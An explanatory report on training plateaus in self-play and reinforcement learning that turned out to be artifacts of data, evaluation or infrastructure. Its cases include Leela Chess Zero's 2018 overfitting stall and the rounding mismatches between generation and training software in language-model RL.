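# Plateaus in Iterated Self-Training That Turned Out to Be Artifacts

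## Self-training loops, plateaus and artifacts

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model learns from its own outputs. A chess program plays millions of games against itself and learns from the results. A language model attempts thousands of mathematics problems and learns from those attempts that reached the right answer. Developers like these methods because the supply of training material no longer depends on people, whose time is scarce and expensive. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give a second reason in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*: human feedback may carry too little information to improve a model further once it comes close to the level of its human teachers.

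Scores in iterated self-training tend to rise quickly, then slowly, then stop rising. Sometimes this is because the model has reached its limit. But in several documented cases, the same model improved further after someone changed the training data, the software or the way of measuring. Telling real limits from such artifacts matters for forecasts of AI progress and for safety arguments that rely on a system being unable to do something.

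### One turn of the loop

In a self-training loop, a model generates outputs, and a scoring step grades them or discards the bad ones. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make outputs like those that scored well more likely. The updated model generates the next set of outputs.

Yang and colleagues require that such a loop run without continuing human annotation or correction, and that each round build on the results of the previous one. The loop may include outside parts, such as a checking program, a reward model (a second model that grades outputs) or a stronger teacher, as long as nobody has to operate them by hand. A loop may therefore stall because of one of these parts rather than the model being trained.

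Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, ran a bare version of the loop on Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote candidate solutions to 256 mathematics problems, then trained on the ones that passed a filter. One variant kept the solutions whose final answer matched the known answer. Another used no known answers. The model solved each problem eight times, and the filter kept the solutions that agreed with the majority. The filter matters a lot because if five of the eight attempts make the same mistake, the model trains on that mistake. A loop that checks its own answers can improve the model roughly where it recognizes right answers better than it produces them.

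In self-play, a model generates its training data by playing against itself or setting itself problems. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes the standard example, AlphaZero, which was trained from random play to superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. To choose a move, the program uses both outputs to guide a search, with 800 simulations per move during training. It plays both sides this way to the end of the game, which is scored by the rules of the game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's outcome estimate toward the actual result and its move probabilities toward those produced by the search. The updated network plays the next games,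 and in chess this cycle continued for 44 million games.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) explains that search keeps the loop improving. Looking ahead produces better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network improves by imitating them, and a better network in turn improves the search. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played 25,000 games per round and adopted a new network only if it won 55% of its games against the best one so far. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and updated a single network continually.

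Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In self-distillation, the teacher is an earlier or better-informed copy of the student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the better-informed kind, in which the teacher receives a solution, a demonstration or feedback that the student will not normally have in use, and the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one language model as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes a solution. The teacher is also given the reference answer, and it produces its own probabilities for each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in the student's solution. Training shifts the student's probabilities toward the teacher's, and the updated student writes the next batch of solutions. This method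 corrects the student at every token, whereas a checker would give one mark for the whole solution.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with such a checker, a program that tests whether each answer is right. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical set-up in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. For each update, the model makes 16 complete attempts, or rollouts, at each of 48 mathematics problems, and the checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The update depends on how far each rollout's reward is above or below the average for its problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is −0.5, so each correct rollout counts +1.5 and each wrong one −0.5 (before some rescaling), and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Generation and training use separate machines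 and software. Of 80 graphics processors, 64 generate rollouts while 16 compute the updates and send the new parameters back.

### Pass@k and Elo

A plateau is always a plateau in some measured quantity. For language models that is usually the share of problems solved, and it depends on how many tries the model gets. Let q be the chance that one attempt at a given problem succeeds. All of k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

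pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability q = 0.02 on each attempt, pass@1 is 2% and pass@64 is about 73%. Training that raises q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 40 points to pass@1 but practically nothing to pass@64, which was already almost 100%. A run can therefore appear to have plateaued on one measure while the other is still improving.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) scores a set of problems by computing pass@k for each problem and then averaging the results. Averaging q first can give a much higher value. For example, if one problem has q = 0.5 and the model never solves another, their average pass@10 is about 50%, whereas applying the formula to their average q of 0.25 gives 94%.

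Estimating q from a handful of attempts brings an error in the other direction. As *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows, putting a measured success rate straight into the formula gives a result that is too low on average. The remedy is to make n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often k attempts drawn from those n without replacement would all be failures:

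pass@k ≈ 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

With one correct attempt out of four, this calculation gives a pass@2 of 0.50, while the naive calculation gives 0.44. q can be above zero even when every attempt fails. Xu and colleagues point out that after 128 failures in a row, q could still be as high as 0.023 at 95% confidence. After 64 failures, the same upper limit is 0.046, or nearly one success in twenty.

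Xu and colleagues estimated how much of a test result is noise by running a frozen control, an untrained copy of the model, through the same evaluation as the trained models. Because the copy has learned nothing, any change in its results comes from the measurement.

The usual measure of a game-playing program's strength is Elo, a rating based on results against other players. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 200 points about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them, so points a program gains against its own earlier versions may not carry over to other opponents. When Silver and colleagues rated successive versions of AlphaZero, they included an outside program in the tournaments (for chess, the conventional engine Stockfish) and anchored that program's rating to published values.

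### Plateaus, ceilings and recipes

A plateau is a stretch of training in which measured performance does not rise. Researchers have to choose how long that stretch must be. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) took the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after 30 consecutive steps without significant improvement in training reward or test performance. If they had required 300 steps, they might have found no plateau in the same run.

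A ceiling is the level that performance would approach with unlimited further training. Nobody observes a ceiling. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to the part of the run that exists, and the estimate carries an error of its own. A ceiling also belongs to a recipe, the full set of training choices: data, loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), numerical precision, batch size, output length and so on. Khatri and colleagues fit the curve

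R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

and label it as holding for a fixed model and fixed training data. C is the computing effort spent so far, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point on held-out problems, which come from the same source as the training problems but stay out of training. R0 is the pass rate from which the curve starts and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the effort at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Changing the loss function or the batch size moved A in their experiments, so one model can have many ceilings.

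For a long run with an eight-billion-parameter model, they estimated A = 0.645 and B = 1.70. The pass rates below use these estimates with illustrative values of R0 = 0.30 and Cmid = 5,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The middle column shows the pass rates for B = 1.70, and the right-hand column shows them for B = 0.50 with everything else unchanged.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, B = 1.70 | Pass rate, B = 0.50 |
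|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| 20,000 | 0.615 | 0.530 |
| 50,000 | 0.638 | 0.562 |
| 100,000 | 0.643 | 0.582 |

The flatness of a curve alone is poor evidence of how much a run can still improve. Of two runs with the same A, the one with B = 1.70 gains half a point from the second 50,000 hours and is almost at its ceiling. The one with B = 0.50 gains two points, which is easy to mistake for no gain over so many hours, but it is still more than six points below its ceiling.

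### When a plateau counts as an artifact

People usually report a plateau with a claim attached, such as "this model can go no further". The plateau was an artifact, relative to that claim, if changing something the claim does not cover raised performance. The claim in this example covers only the model, so the training problems, the loss function, the precision of the arithmetic and the permitted length of the answers can all be changed. If any such change makes the same model improve again, the claim was wrong. Switching to a larger model does not test the claim, because the claim was about the original model.

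People are most likely to disagree about changes of data. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR until it met their definition of a plateau. They then collected 197 training problems that the model had failed in all 64 attempts, and used the reference solutions to steer it toward correct solutions it might plausibly have written unaided. This worked for 147 problems. They trained the model on those solutions and then resumed the original RLVR recipe. The model's best average score on three sets of competition problems was 66.8%, compared with 61.9% for a copy that had just continued with RLVR.

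Whether the plateau was an artifact depends on the claim being tested. The same model went on to gain 4.9 points, so the plateau was an artifact if it was taken to show that Qwen3-8B can go no further. But Wu and colleagues got that gain by changing both the data and the procedure, which makes it a better method and leaves intact the narrower claim that RLVR on the original data takes Qwen3-8B to about 62%. The experiment also doesn't refute the claim that the model cannot improve "without more outside information", since the steering needed worked solutions, whereas plain RLVR needs only a verdict on each answer. It is a mistake to quote a flat RLVR curve, which supports only these narrower claims, as evidence that the model itself can't improve.

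The narrowest claim is "this recipe levels off here". The recipe includes every training choice, so only a longer run, a measurement error, or software that doesn't implement the recipe as written can overturn the claim.

A change that raises the level refutes the claim, but a change that does nothing doesn't prove it, because an untried change might still work. A higher score at a given budget doesn't show that the ceiling is higher, since a change may raise B without changing A. That would refute the claim that the run has stopped, but not a claim about the ceiling.

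### Where the cause can lie

The cause of a plateau can lie in the data, the representation, the evaluation or the infrastructure. This report classifies each cause by where someone made the change that raised the plateau.

- Data: the problems, games or solutions on which the loop trains. When all 16 rollouts at a problem succeed, or all fail, each of them equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update.
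- Representation: the form in which inputs reach the model and outputs leave it. AlphaZero reads a chess position as a stack of 119 grids, one of which holds the number of moves without progress. Without that grid, a position on the verge of an automatic draw could look the same to the network as one with plenty of time left.
- Evaluation: the scoring inside the loop, and the tests that track progress from outside. In experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), some checkers that systematically accepted certain wrong answers made RLVR level off below the height it reached with a clean checker.
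- Infrastructure: the hardware and software that carry out the recipe. Khatri and colleagues' generating and training software computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, and doing the last layer's arithmetic in 32-bit precision on both sides raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. If the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem, the model learns nothing from it. In the training logs the problem looks too hard, which would be a data issue, but it belongs under evaluation because fixing the checker would allow the run to progress.

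## How a stalled self-play run was diagnosed: Leela Chess Zero in 2018

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reproduction of AlphaZero for chess. Volunteers generate self-play games on their computers, and the project's developers train the network on those games and send the new version back to the volunteers. In early May 2018, the program's rating started to fall after a long climb. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) is the developers' running account of what they tried. ID253 is network number 253, and the project was producing about six new networks a day at the time.

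The rating was self-play Elo, a crude measure over short stretches, but testers also saw little progress against an outside opponent. In *LCZero*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, Laskos (2018) reported playing a range of networks against a standard engine and found that the total gain from network 227 to network 261 was barely larger than the margin of error. In the same thread, a contributor called jkiliani listed the causes the project suspected, including a change to the search, a fault in the cache that stores the network's outputs, and overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones.

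Two days later, in *Lczero stalled in progress?*, Flesher (2018) asked the same forum why the program had stopped improving. A member called Milos thought Leela had reached its limit, because "saturation always happens sooner or later". Bojun Guo suspected that the networks had been overfitting all along and that a small change in training had made the overfitting obvious. A member called syzygy noticed that the problem had started on 3 May, the day version 0.8 of the software came out, and suspected a new bug among its hundred or so changes.

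Albert Silver, also in Flesher's thread, posted a position in which Leela would not capture an undefended queen. Network 242 gave the capture a probability of 91.7%, but networks 243, 244 and 245 gave it 17.8%, 14.4% and 0.8%. At the usual pace, all four networks would have come out within about half a day. This counted against Milos's answer, because a program that had merely reached the limit of its ability would not lose the ability to take a queen.

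### The repairs

The developers found that the program that played the games ignored two grids in Leela's AlphaZero-style input, while the training software filled them in. One grid holds the fifty-move count, the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the other consists entirely of ones. The network was learning from information it didn't have when it played. Version 0.10 of the program corrected this at about network 271. The rating jumped for one round of training and then resumed falling.

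Next, the developers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, to between a half and a fifth of its previous values. This helped a little for a few rounds, but then the fall resumed.

The loss function was a weighted sum of the errors in the network's move probabilities and in its outcome estimate. At about network 287, the developers then cut the weight of the outcome error to 0.25. The rating began to rise immediately and was still rising four rounds later. They concluded that overfitting had been the largest factor in the fall, ahead of the ignored grids and the search settings.

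### The oversampling calculation

The developers traced the overfitting to how often they trained. Volunteers were generating about 160,000 games a day, with about 135 positions in an average game:

160,000 × 135 = 21,600,000 new positions a day

Training each network took 50,000 steps with 1,024 positions per step, or 51.2 million positions. At six networks a day, this comes to

6 × 51,200,000 = 307,200,000 positions used a day

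Dividing 307.2 million by 21.6 million gives 14.2, so training used each position about 14 times on average. The developers thought the right number was one or slightly less.

Such repetition especially harms the outcome estimate. All 135 positions of a game are labeled with the same result, and each differs from its neighbor by a single move. After enough repetitions, the network can reduce its error by memorizing who won a particular game, which doesn't help it evaluate new games. The search then uses these poor estimates to choose moves in the next batch of games, and the next network trains on those games.

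The remedy was to wait longer between networks. Using each position only once would take about 379,000 games per network, more than two days of the volunteers' output. The project had been training a new network after about 27,000. On 19 May the developers decided to wait for 100,000 to 500,000 new games before training each network. With the same number of steps per network, that would lower the average to between 3.8 and 0.8 uses per position.

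### How well the evidence supports overfitting

The timing supports the developers' conclusion. The rating kept falling for about 16 networks after they repaired the ignored grids, and it rose as soon as they cut the weight of the outcome error. The grid bug had been in the program since version 0.5, so Leela had gained strength for some time despite it. Syzygy had already objected on the forum that the repair seemed to correct a change from 8 April, which could hardly explain a fall that began in May. The project's training graphs and the developers' analysis of the network's two outputs also pointed to overfitting.

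Controlled experiments at OpenAI give independent evidence that reusing data harms learning. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained programs to play the video game Dota 2 and varied only how many times each piece of data was used in training. Using it two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the program from ever learning to play competently. These were week-long runs from scratch with a different learning algorithm, and the numbers don't carry over to Leela, which had improved for a long time despite heavy reuse.

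The weakest part of the case is that the developers changed several things within a few days. Besides making the repairs above, they switched off first-play-urgency reduction in the training games. This setting affects how the search values moves it has not yet tried. They didn't rerun the same stretch of training changing only the outcome weight. Jkiliani had mentioned a promising test that restarted training from an earlier checkpoint on the new games, but the developers' later account doesn't give its result.

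The grid repair failed to stop the fall, but this also matters less than it seems, because games from the faulty version stayed in the training data for a while and 16 networks took less than three days. A developer called Error323 proposed going back to an earlier network and letting version 0.10 refill the training data before resuming. The project decided against this, so nobody learned what the repair would have done on clean data.

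The rating started to recover after the project cut the outcome weight, while training still used each position many times. The recovery therefore ties the trouble to the outcome estimate, but it doesn't show that the 14-fold reuse caused the trouble. Four rounds was also a short test by the project's own later standards. Leela Chess Zero's guide for volunteers, *Lc0 training* (2018), told readers to ignore short-term changes in self-play Elo.

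The oversampling figure looks less decisive in light of a later run, test10, whose strength also leveled off and then fell in July 2018. Dubslow, a contributor to the project, calculated in *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems* that training had recently used each position only about 1.02 times, yet the outcome estimate had been overfitting since close to the start of the run. Dubslow argued that neighboring positions are so alike that even one use each is at the top end of what works, and proposed about 0.5 uses per position.

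Dubslow thought that overfitting had been weakening the networks long before each slump, and that their rising strength hid the damage until one more change triggered the decline. That change was a lower learning rate in test10 and, in the original run, a search setting altered in version 0.8, which would explain why the trouble started on the day of that release. Dubslow also recalled that the original run had gained a lot of Elo in the networks numbered above 300, so the recovery lasted well beyond the first four rounds.

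Others were still looking for a bug. A later discussion in *20x256 Leela seemed quite strong* (2018) records that, at the end of May, Albert Silver reported a "serious hunt" for something that had gone wrong when the project switched to a larger network.

Overfitting is the most likely cause, but the developers did not prove it. The claim that Leela had reached its limit is much less plausible. The ignored grids, the reuse of positions and the search settings were all separate from the network's capacity, and the same run gained strength again after the developers changed its training. The plateau was therefore an artifact, whichever fault contributed most to it.

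### Leela's later strength

Test10 produced the project's first high-quality networks. When it leveled off again in August, the developers announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) that it had "reached its limit," and they restarted training from scratch. They planned larger batches to reduce overfitting and another fix to let the network use the fifty-move count. Test10 had become strong without that count, which is further evidence that losing it wasn't enough to stop the original run.

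In May 2019, Leela beat the conventional engine Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the final of TCEC, a championship for chess programs. It beat Stockfish again in the 2020 final, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller) reports that Leela passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020, relying solely on the community's resources. The paper cites the project itself, which makes the same claim in *What is Lc0?* (2021).

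By then the project had changed the network's design, so this success doesn't show how far the network of May 2018 could have gone. But it does show that the limit of what volunteers could achieve through self-play was far above that month's curve.

### Stalls in other self-play projects

Minigo is a reproduction of AlphaZero for the game of Go, built on Google's cloud computers. Its developers described more than a dozen training runs in a log titled *Results*. In the third run, in early 2018, the network's error in predicting winners fell far below the level they expected from published work. But the network also gave wildly different estimates for the same board after a rotation or reflection, which makes no difference in Go. The developers had rewritten the software that prepared the training data, and a bug in the new version turned the training targets into what was effectively noise.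 They stopped the run.

A longer stall affected later versions 9, 10 and 12, which reached professional strength but could not beat the best open-source Go programs. The developers adjusted the learning-rate schedule, the mix of training games and the way the search grouped its calculations, but none of these changes closed the gap.

A change to how the search valued untried moves did close the gap. Leela's developers had come to suspect the same part of their own search. Minigo had given an untried move the value of the position it would be played from. AlphaGo Zero had counted it as a loss, which makes a search follow a good line much deeper before trying alternatives. Minigo's developers learned this from Leela's forums and switched to AlphaGo Zero's method at about the 280th network of version 14. The network became much stronger and soon surpassed all its predecessors. It was also the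 first Minigo network that could consistently read ladders, which are long forced sequences in which a player has only one good move at each turn.

Minigo's developers then did something close to the rerun that Leela's case lacks, training version 15 with the new setting from the beginning. It overtook version 14 early on and ended slightly stronger. The developers also worried that version 14 might be beating older versions only by exploiting those versions' weakness at ladders, but they concluded from its results against outside programs that the gain was real. After ten days of training from scratch, the system described in *Minigo* (2019) could play evenly against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two of the strongest publicly available Go programs.

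OpenAI's Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. During that time, Berner and colleagues changed the game version, the inputs or the network more than twenty times, and each time carried over the trained parameters, a procedure they called surgery. Afterward they trained a second program, Rerun, from scratch in the final set-up. With about a fifth of the computation, Rerun beat the finished OpenAI Five in over 98% of games.

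Berner and colleagues attributed the lower plateau of the original program to surgery. They had only one run of each kind to compare, but Rerun had the same architecture and played the same game, so neither the architecture nor the game can have set the original's limit. They also stopped Rerun while it was still improving. Their result suggests that earlier training can still affect a network after the set-up is right. Leela's developers took that risk in May 2018 when they repaired the run without going back to an earlier network, so the faults may have weakened Leela by more than it later recovered.

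## Rounding errors between the software that generates and the software that trains

Leela's trouble came partly from a mismatch between the program that played the games and the software that trained the network, which handled two input grids differently. Reinforcement learning on language models also uses one program to generate and another to train. Even with the same parameters and the same text, the two can compute different probabilities for a token because they round differently. The difference for any one token is usually tiny, but in several projects these differences were enough to stop a run from improving.

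### Why two programs run one model

Most of the time in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers; *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 80%. A language model has to write an answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. Specialized programs, such as vLLM, do this quickly for many answers at once. A separate training program receives the finished answer, so it can process all the tokens in parallel. It computes the gradient, the direction in which to move each parameter to make good answers more likely.

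In principle, both programs compute the same probabilities, but rounding can make their results differ. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, the 16-bit format that developers usually use to train language models, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Suppose a program adds 1, 0.003 and 0.003, and rounds to BF16 after each addition. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1.003 each time and rounds back to 1, so the total is 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to about 1.0078.

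The generating and training programs split up their sums differently and round at different points. The resulting errors pass through the model's layers to the token probabilities. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny error can change which subnetworks the router picks.

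### How the difference reaches the update

Many training methods multiply each token's contribution to the gradient by an importance ratio:

ρ = (training program's probability for the token) / (generating program's probability for the token)

The ratio corrects for answers that came from a slightly different model than the one in training. Usually the two differ because the training program has made a few updates since it last sent its parameters to the generating program. Rounding adds a difference even when the parameters are identical.

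Suppose the model has to choose between two tokens, X and Y. The training program gives each a probability of 0.500, but the generating program gives X 0.505 and Y 0.495. Suppose also that both tokens lead to correct answers equally often, and that every answer counts +1. Training then has no reason to prefer either token. Each answer containing X pushes the model's score for X up by 0.5, and each answer containing Y pushes it down by 0.5. But X turns up slightly more often, so the average push is

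0.505 × 0.5 − 0.495 × 0.5 = +0.005

Training therefore makes X more likely only because of rounding. If the answers had all counted −1, training would have made X less likely. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) derive the general rule that the error pulls the training program's probabilities toward the generating program's wherever answers tend to succeed, and pushes them away wherever answers tend to fail.

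The importance ratios are 0.500/0.505, or about 0.990, for X and 0.500/0.495, or about 1.010, for Y. Multiplying by them removes the error:

0.505 × (0.500/0.505) × 0.5 − 0.495 × (0.500/0.495) × 0.5 = 0

Not every method makes this correction. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes a standard method that uses the training program to compute both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio. The ratio then starts at exactly 1, and the rounding difference goes uncorrected.

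Correcting token by token is also incomplete, because the earlier tokens in the answer came from the generating program too. A full correction uses the ratio for the whole answer, which is the product of its token ratios. If every token's ratio were 0.99, the ratio for a 1,000-token answer would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If the errors were 1% up or down at random, they would largely cancel, but a typical 1,000-token answer would still be off by a factor of about 1.4, and a 10,000-token answer by about 2.7. Some answers would then count several times as much as others because of rounding. Developers therefore cap the ratios or throw out answers with extreme ones, which brings back some of the original error.

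A capped correction can be sufficient. Qiu and colleagues deliberately generated answers in an 8-bit format, which made generation up to 44% faster but increased the mismatch. An eight-billion-parameter model lost accuracy without a correction. With a correction that capped token ratios at 2, it closely tracked a run that generated answers in BF16.

### The plateau in MiniMax-M1

The company MiniMax ran into this problem while training a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active for each token. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the mismatch "prevented reward growth". In a summary of a technical seminar, MiniMax (2025) described "initial plateaus" when the team tried to train on longer outputs, where rounding errors can build up over more tokens.

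The team compared the two programs' probabilities for the same tokens. The correlation should have been 1, but it was about 0.9. Checking the model layer by layer, they traced most of the error to the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible token. Some values in that layer were very large, and BF16 rounds large numbers coarsely. Between 64 and 128, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.5 apart. After the team switched this layer to 32-bit arithmetic, the correlation rose to about 0.99 and the reward began to grow.

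This plateau was an artifact of the infrastructure, because the same model improved once its two programs agreed more closely. Besides fixing the precision, the team changed the settings of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, after finding that common defaults could keep training from converging. Smaller models of a conventional design had not shown the mismatch, so a team that tested its software only on those would have missed it.

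### What the fix was worth in ScaleRL

Khatri and colleagues adopted MiniMax's fix, which raised their fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems under different recipes.

The researchers trained the same recipe three times to measure how much a fitted ceiling varies by chance. The estimates fell within 0.015 of the middle value, and the researchers set the margin of error at 0.02. The gain of 0.09 is more than four times that margin. But the three runs used the finished recipe, which was stable for 16,000 GPU-hours, while the baseline for the precision test became unstable after about 3,500. The baseline's estimated ceiling of 0.52 was therefore fitted to a short curve, and its margin of error is probably wider than 0.02.

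Khatri and colleagues then combined the best settings into a recipe they named ScaleRL and removed them one at a time, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. Removing the precision fix now had little effect, and all the variants had ceilings within the margin of error. The earlier nine-point difference therefore depended on the rest of the original recipe as well as the precision fix.

The loss function may explain this. The original recipe used a loss called DAPO, under which the model stops learning from a token once its importance ratio passes a limit close to 1, such as 1.26 for a token that training is making more likely. A rounding error can push a ratio past that limit. ScaleRL used CISPO, which MiniMax had introduced with M1. CISPO caps the ratio but lets the model keep learning from every token, and Khatri and colleagues got similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. MiniMax had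 found that under the older kind of loss, models tended to stop learning from rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which a model uses to change course in its reasoning. Khatri and colleagues also report that the precision fix gives large gains with losses like DAPO because it reduces numerical instability.

The fix did help when they applied ScaleRL to Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model. This agrees with MiniMax's experience and with the sensitivity of routers to small errors. Finding the fix unnecessary on a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) would not have justified leaving it out for Scout.

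### Other settings that moved the ceiling

In the experiments that led to ScaleRL, replacing DAPO with CISPO also raised the ceiling by a large margin. With DAPO, loosening the limit on the ratio raised the ceiling, but loosening it too far lowered the ceiling again. The table shows how output length, batch size and model size affected the fits for ScaleRL.

| Run | Ceiling (A) | Steepness (B) | GPU-hours to half the gain (Cmid) |
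|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, 768 answers per update, about 14,000 tokens per answer | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Same, with about 32,000 tokens per answer | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Same as first row, with 2,048 answers per update | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Same as first row, with 512 answers per update | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 0.035, which is more than the margin of error but much less than the gain from the precision fix in the earlier recipe. Both changes also more than quadrupled the computation needed to get halfway to the ceiling, so they would have looked like mistakes in a short comparison. The difference between 512 and 768 answers per update is too small to be meaningful. With small batches, performance on separate benchmarks also stagnated early, even while the model was still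 improving on held-out problems from its training set.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens and answers and how to rescale rewards, mainly affected speed. Training reached a similar ceiling much sooner when the generating program received new parameters after every update, even in the middle of an answer, than when generation and training alternated. Dividing a fixed batch differently between problems and attempts at each problem left the fitted curve almost unchanged.

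Whether a setting moves the ceiling or changes speed also depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues put the DAPO loss back into the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved, but B, which measures speed, fell from 2.01 to 1.77. The same change of loss had moved the ceiling in the earlier recipe.

### The dispute over the root cause

Researchers agree that the mismatch can ruin a run, but they disagree about why such small errors do so much damage. The cause affects what a developer should check before concluding that a plateau is the model's limit.

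*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to the BF16 number format. FP16, an older 16-bit format, is eight times more precise but can't store numbers above about 66,000. Developers adopted BF16 because its much wider range makes training from scratch easier. Qi and colleagues argue that a model's values have settled into a known range by the time reinforcement learning starts, so precision matters more than range. When they recomputed the probabilities of finished answers, the mismatch over a whole answer was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The BF16 mismatch also grew with answer length.

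To test how these rounding errors affect training, researchers chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved in 20% to 80% of its attempts. Because the model could already solve every problem some of the time, a sound training method should have brought its accuracy close to 100%. A standard method in BF16 peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Of the corrections tried in BF16, only one, which used whole-answer ratios, stayed stable, and it peaked at 95%. With FP16 in both the generating and the training software, the model reached 99%. It also scored 39% on a separate mathematics competition, against 34% for the stable BF16 run.

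The 95% would have been easy to mistake for the model's limit, because that run was stable and already corrected for the mismatch. The gain can't come only from generating answers in a more precise number format, since the untrained model did about equally well in both formats. Keeping BF16 for training but generating in 32-bit precision also prevented collapse, though it made generation nearly three times slower.

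In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the mismatch to the way training amplifies rounding errors. They trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. In the smaller one, the mismatch rose sharply after about 300 steps, just as accuracy on held-out problems collapsed. The gradients had also been growing, although they should shrink as a model learns its training problems. This suggested that noise was coming to dominate them. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its value kept the mismatch low, even though the two programs were unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, late in training, the parameters move into a region where rounding errors have larger effects, but they call this an open question.

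Their remedy lowers the learning rate in response to the length of the answers. In both models, average length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 after roughly 100 steps. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the length, so this jump raises the upper limit by a factor of 9 to 16. The actual error need not have grown that much. Their schedule first halves the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurred, then halves it again at the same interval until it reaches a tenth of its original value. Halving the learning rate halves the progress per step but cuts the damage from noise to about a quarter.

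This schedule stabilized both models. Switching to FP16 alone did not prevent collapse, but FP16 with the schedule was stable. This is strong evidence that FP16 is not a complete cure, but weaker evidence that rounding isn't the root cause, because a lower learning rate would slow most runaway errors, whatever their cause. The figure of 1.8 also comes from only two closely related models.

Ke and colleagues found that training can collapse when the generating and training programs round at different points. Their experiments used compilation, which merges several operations into one. A merged operation can keep its intermediate results in 32-bit precision, while separate operations round each one to BF16. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled programs. Training was stable when both programs were compiled or both were uncompiled, and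 it collapsed in the two mixed cases. Turning compilation off in the generating program made one mixed case stable even though that program then rounded more often, so agreement between the programs mattered more than precision.

They then changed the training program to round where the generating program did in three parts of the model. Four models that had collapsed with the default software now trained stably. Changing only the part that encodes each token's position was enough in every run. Yet in the three models they analyzed, changing all three parts reduced the average mismatch per token by only 9% to 25%, and changing the position encoding alone by 3% to 22%. In two of those three models, raising the precision of just one of the other parts increased the mismatch. All four models belong to the Qwen family, and all the training problems were mathematical, so other designs may be sensitive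 in other places.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

These explanations may all be partly right. Rounding could introduce the error, where the error occurs could determine how much harm it does, and training could amplify it. Further observations would show how much each contributes.

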